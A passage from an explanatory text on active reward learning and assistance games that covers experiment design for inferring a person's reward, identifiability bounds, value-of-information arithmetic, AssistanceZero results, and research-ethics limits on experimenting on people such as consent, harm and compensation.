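### Looking for costly mistakes

Under the greedy rule, the assistant tries to eliminate as many rewards as possible, but the previous section showed that some differences between rewards never affect a decision. Kleine Buening and colleagues instead look for the environment in which the learner's uncertainty would do the most damage.

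The learner starts with a probability for each possible reward. In each environment, it finds the behaviour with the smallest expected loss compared with what someone who knew the true reward would achieve. It then asks the person to act in the environment where this smallest loss is greatest:

max over environments of [min over behaviours of E(best achievable value − value achieved)].

Suppose an assistant considers the subscriber's true reward and the rival reward equally likely. With a monthly credit on plan B, the same behaviour is best under both rewards, so the expected loss is zero and an assistant following the rule would never choose this experiment. It would instead make applications from plan B fail, because even the best compromise then has an expected loss of 0.13 units for someone on that plan.

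The assistant can also use the rule to decide when to stop experimenting. If the loss is zero in every available environment, the assistant can act optimally in all of them by using the average of the remaining rewards, even if it still doesn't know which reward is true.

This method found every goal in the first section's lava maze. Three random mazes did not reveal them all, and some random mazes had no route to a goal. The researchers also ran harder tests with a continuous maze and simulated robots. The learner received 50 demonstrations, inferred a reward, and used it to train a new robot in ten unfamiliar environments. In the table, a score of 100 matches the demonstrator's performance and 0 matches random behaviour.

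| Task | Chosen environments | Random environments | One environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 71 | 53 | 52 |
| Hopper (a one-legged robot) | 52 | 56 | 34 |
| HalfCheetah (a two-legged runner) | 35 | 40 | 16 |
| Swimmer | 69 | 53 | 44 |

Carefully chosen environments clearly outperformed a single environment, but they outperformed randomly varied ones on only two of the four tasks. The differences on the other two were within the margin of error. In the swimming task, a program that copied the demonstrator without inferring any reward scored 130. An assistant that can vary conditions using few resources may therefore get much of the benefit from random variation, and should save careful design for experiments that require many resources or are hard on people.

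The same idea works when people compare recorded behaviour. *CRED* (2026) describes a robot that chooses an environment and two routes through it, asks which route the person prefers, and updates its beliefs. Changing the environment helps because the same path may cross grass in one environment and gravel in another.

### When an experiment passes the rank test but reveals little

As an earlier section showed, two environments can pass the rank test and still be too similar to reveal much. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that the test alone is not enough when data are limited.

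The singular values of the table of coefficients show how serious the problem is. Each is the factor by which the table scales a change in the unknown values in a particular direction. The smallest is always zero because of the usual unidentified constant. The second smallest corresponds to the change that is hardest to detect among those that matter. If it equals z, an error of size e in the measured log probabilities can produce an error of up to e/z in the values.

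The assistant may also have to estimate the transition probabilities. Rolland and colleagues prove that the true environments pass the rank test if the second smallest singular value of the estimated table exceeds

ε √(2k) max(β₁, β₂),

where k is the number of actions, β₁ and β₂ are the discount factors in the two environments, and ε limits the error in each action's estimated transition probabilities. With two actions and β = 0.5, the threshold is simply ε. An error of one percentage point in the chance that an application from plan B fails gives an ε of about 0.014.

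The table compares the original failed-applications experiment with the earlier, timid version in which only one application in a hundred fails.

| | All applications from plan B fail | One in a hundred fails |
|---|---|---|
| Rank (3 is enough) | 3 | 3 |
| Second smallest singular value | 0.30 | 0.0027 |
| Error in the failure chance that the test tolerates | 21 percentage points | 0.19 percentage points |
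| True application rate on plan B | 40% | 74.8% |
| Inferred V(A) − V(B) if the measured rate is one point too low | 3.09 | About 20 |

The true value of V(A) − V(B) is 3.01. In the first experiment, a one-point mistake hardly matters, but in the second it makes plan A look more than six times as attractive as it is.

To estimate the failure chance in the timid experiment from records, the assistant would need about 10,000 applications to meet the test's requirement reliably. Rolland and colleagues show that halving ε takes roughly four times as much data. If the assistant instead decides by lottery which applications to ignore, it already knows the failure chance and doesn't need to estimate it, but it must still measure the subscriber's response. An experiment that misses the threshold might still be sound, because the test is designed to be conservative.

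*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses an angle to measure how much two environments differ. In each environment, potential shaping produces a set of reward changes that don't affect behaviour. Both sets include adding a constant to the reward, and the "second principal angle" measures how far apart the sets are otherwise. This angle is 19° for the full experiment and 0.14° for the timid one. The larger it is, the better the recovered reward works in any new environment.

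*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the earlier paper also proves a converse for similar environments, namely that a reward learned in one works well in the other if even the largest angle between them is small. An assistant that expects only minor changes to the phone rules therefore doesn't need a dramatic experiment, but one that needs a reward it can use under any rules should look for strong contrasts.

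### Deciding when information is worth its cost

So far the assistant has learned first and helped later. An assistance game combines the two. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, define it with these ingredients, given here in the notation of the earlier sections:

- In each situation s, the person takes an action a_H and the assistant takes an action a_R.
- A parameter θ describes what the person wants. The person knows θ, and the assistant knows only how likely each value is at the start.
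- Both actions affect what happens next, through P(s'|s, a_H, a_R).
- Both sides receive the same reward, r(s, a_H, a_R; θ).

The person chooses according to π_H(a_H|s, θ). The assistant can't see θ, so it bases its choices on the whole history of situations and actions. Both try to maximise the expected total of β^(t−1) r(s_t, a_H,t, a_R,t; θ) over the periods t. Learning doesn't add to this total by itself, so information is valuable only if it leads to better help.

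Suppose an assistant must choose a new subscriber's plan for each of two months, with β = 0.5. The right plan is worth 3 units a month more than the wrong one, and the assistant is 60% sure that plan A is right. It could also run an experiment in the first month that costs the subscriber c units and reveals the right plan before the second. If we count the wrong plan as zero, the expected totals are:

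- Without the experiment: 0.6 × 3 + 0.5 × 0.6 × 3 = 2.7
- With the experiment: 0.6 × 3 − c + 0.5 × 3 = 3.3 − c

The experiment is worthwhile if it costs less than 0.6 units, or $6 at the earlier rate of $10 a unit. In general, the assistant should pay at most β(1 − p)g, where p is its confidence in its best guess and g is the monthly gain from being right. If it were 95% sure, the limit would fall to 75 cents. At the original 60% confidence, the limit would double to $12 if the subscriber were staying indefinitely, because every later month would benefit.

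### What current algorithms assume about people

Real assistance games are much harder to solve, because the assistant has to plan for everything it might learn. Laidlaw and colleagues built one in Minecraft, where an assistant helps someone build a house but can't see the plan. There are more than 10^400 possible houses. The assistant earns one point for each correct block and loses one for each mistake.

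Standard reinforcement learning did badly because the points were so noisy that the assistant mostly learned to do nothing. Even the best version built only 7% of the house. AssistanceZero separates prediction from action by training a neural network to predict the house and the person's next moves, then using those predictions to search through possible plans. With a simulated person, it built 27% of the house and cut the person's building actions from 200 to 158.

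The assistant also helped real people, who needed significantly fewer actions than when building alone. They rated it 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 4.0 for an expert human helper and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate one. It also learned from corrections. When someone removed a block from a wall that was too high, it removed other blocks.

The assistant trains with simulated people, so all of this depends on a model of how people build. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight such models. Those that assumed people pursue their goal almost perfectly were poor at predicting real people's moves. The model they chose combined planning with imitation of five people recorded over 18 sessions. The approach also assumes that the person knows exactly which house they want and doesn't change their mind.

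In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) model a person whose preference can change from round to round. In each round, the person sees their current preference and acts, and the assistant responds after seeing only the action. The two must work out a shared code for signalling the preference through actions, but each action also affects the reward directly.

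Their algorithms run in a reasonable time and eventually earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. The total shortfall from that 63% grows roughly as T^(3/4) over T rounds, so halving the average shortfall takes about 16 times as many rounds. If the two sides agree on a code beforehand, halving it takes about four times as many. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction if RP ≠ NP, a widely believed conjecture about hard computing problems. The 63% guarantee relies on diminishing returns, as does Amin and Singh's greedy rule.

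This result requires the person to follow a prescribed algorithm that recalculates a joint plan as preferences change. The assistant must also see the reward after each round, which an assistant trying to infer a hidden reward usually can't do. The result allows preferences to change, but not in response to what the assistant does.

In some games, a single action is enough to identify the person's preference. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a person and a robot building one of two shapes from blocks. At one point, the person can place a block on the side or on top. Only the side fits shape 1, but either position fits shape 2.

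A robot that assumes the person is simply building can't become certain of shape 1. If it initially gives shape 1 probability b, seeing a block on the side raises that probability to at most 2b/(1 + b). With b = 0.2, the maximum is one third, so the robot goes on to build shape 2 whatever the person does. But if the person always uses the top for shape 2, and the robot expects this, a block on the side reveals shape 1 immediately. This signal doesn't reduce the reward, because the top is just as good a place to start shape 2. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this mutual reasoning gives an optimal solution whenever every goal has its own signal and no signal reduces the reward.

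Their theorem assumes a perfectly rational person who teaches, and a robot that interprets the teaching as the person intends. A person who isn't teaching will start shape 2 on the side half the time, and the robot will then confidently build shape 1. With b = 0.2, this robot would build the wrong shape in 40% of cases, while the robot that expects no teaching would do so in 20%. Expecting teaching therefore reduces errors here only if more than half of people teach. An earlier section described this danger, although Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that their robot gives people more control because it responds more strongly to what they do.

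### Limits on experimenting on people

An assistance game counts any loss an experiment causes the person, but adding up many people's rewards could justify a painful experiment on a few people whenever enough others benefited. Research ethics is stricter. The Belmont Report, which a US commission published in 1979, asks researchers to respect people's choices, limit harm, and share burdens and benefits fairly.

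**Consent.** US federal rules normally require researchers to obtain informed consent. An ethics board can waive this if, among other conditions, the study involves no more risk than daily life and could not practicably be done with consent. These rules mainly bind publicly funded research, so a company's assistant may fall outside them. In 2012, Facebook changed the emotional content of 689,003 users' news feeds for a week without asking for their consent to the experiment. After the results appeared in 2014, the journal's editor published an expression of concern about consent and the lack of an opt-out.

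Asking for consent can affect the results, because people who know about an experiment may try to teach the assistant or hide things from it. As a reasonable compromise, the assistant can ask people in advance whether they accept small, occasional changes, and explain the purpose of each change afterwards. Whatever they agree to, the assistant should tell the truth about the rules. Secretly ignoring applications would be dishonest and, as an earlier section showed, would also make the assistant infer the wrong reward.

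An assistant should not experiment with decisions like emigration, because restoring the original choices may not undo the effects. If a phone company's new rules make a customer miss a call from a dying relative, the company can restore its old rules but can't give back the call. The experiment may also have a lasting effect on the customer's habits or their trust in the company.

**Harm during the trial.** Participants should be free to leave, a principle that goes back to the Nuremberg Code of 1947. Departures can bias the data, because those who dislike the experiment most will leave first and the rest will seem not to mind. The assistant should therefore count leaving as a response. It should also end the experiment as soon as it can make its decision, much as monitoring committees stop medical trials early.

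The assistant can also compensate people. One month of failed applications costs a subscriber on plan B about 0.88 units, or $9. If the company pays them $9 at the start, regardless of what they then do, the payment doesn't affect their choice between keeping and applying. It also spreads the burden more fairly, since most of the benefit of the experiment may go to other subscribers.

Field experimenters often avoid taking anything away. The Philippine bank described earlier offered a savings account that customers could refuse. When Mexico introduced its Progresa cash payments in 1998, 320 randomly chosen villages began first and another 186 joined about a year and a half later. The government could compare the two groups without permanently excluding either.

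**The smallest sufficient intervention.** The table compares three experiments for a subscriber on plan B. In the third, the company offers once to move them to plan A immediately, without a form, and lets them switch back in the usual way.

| Experiment | Response under the true reward | Response under the rival reward | Effect on the subscriber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications fail permanently | 40% apply | 75% apply | −1.75 units |
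| Applications fail for one month | 40% apply | 75% apply | −0.88 units |
| One offer of an immediate move | 95% accept | 50% accept | +3.06 units |

The one-month failure produces the same response on plan B as the permanent one, at half the cost, but it loses the check on plan A because it doesn't affect subscribers there. The offer is better still. The log odds of accepting it equal V(A) − V(B), so it reveals the missing number directly. It also leaves people better off on average, and it needs only about a third more subscribers for the same precision.

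This works only if the offer's unobserved extras are of the usual size, as with the exit in an earlier section. It also provides no information about β. If a later decision depends on the subscriber's patience, the assistant can add the earlier offers of $10 for applying now and $10 next month, which also take nothing away from the subscriber.
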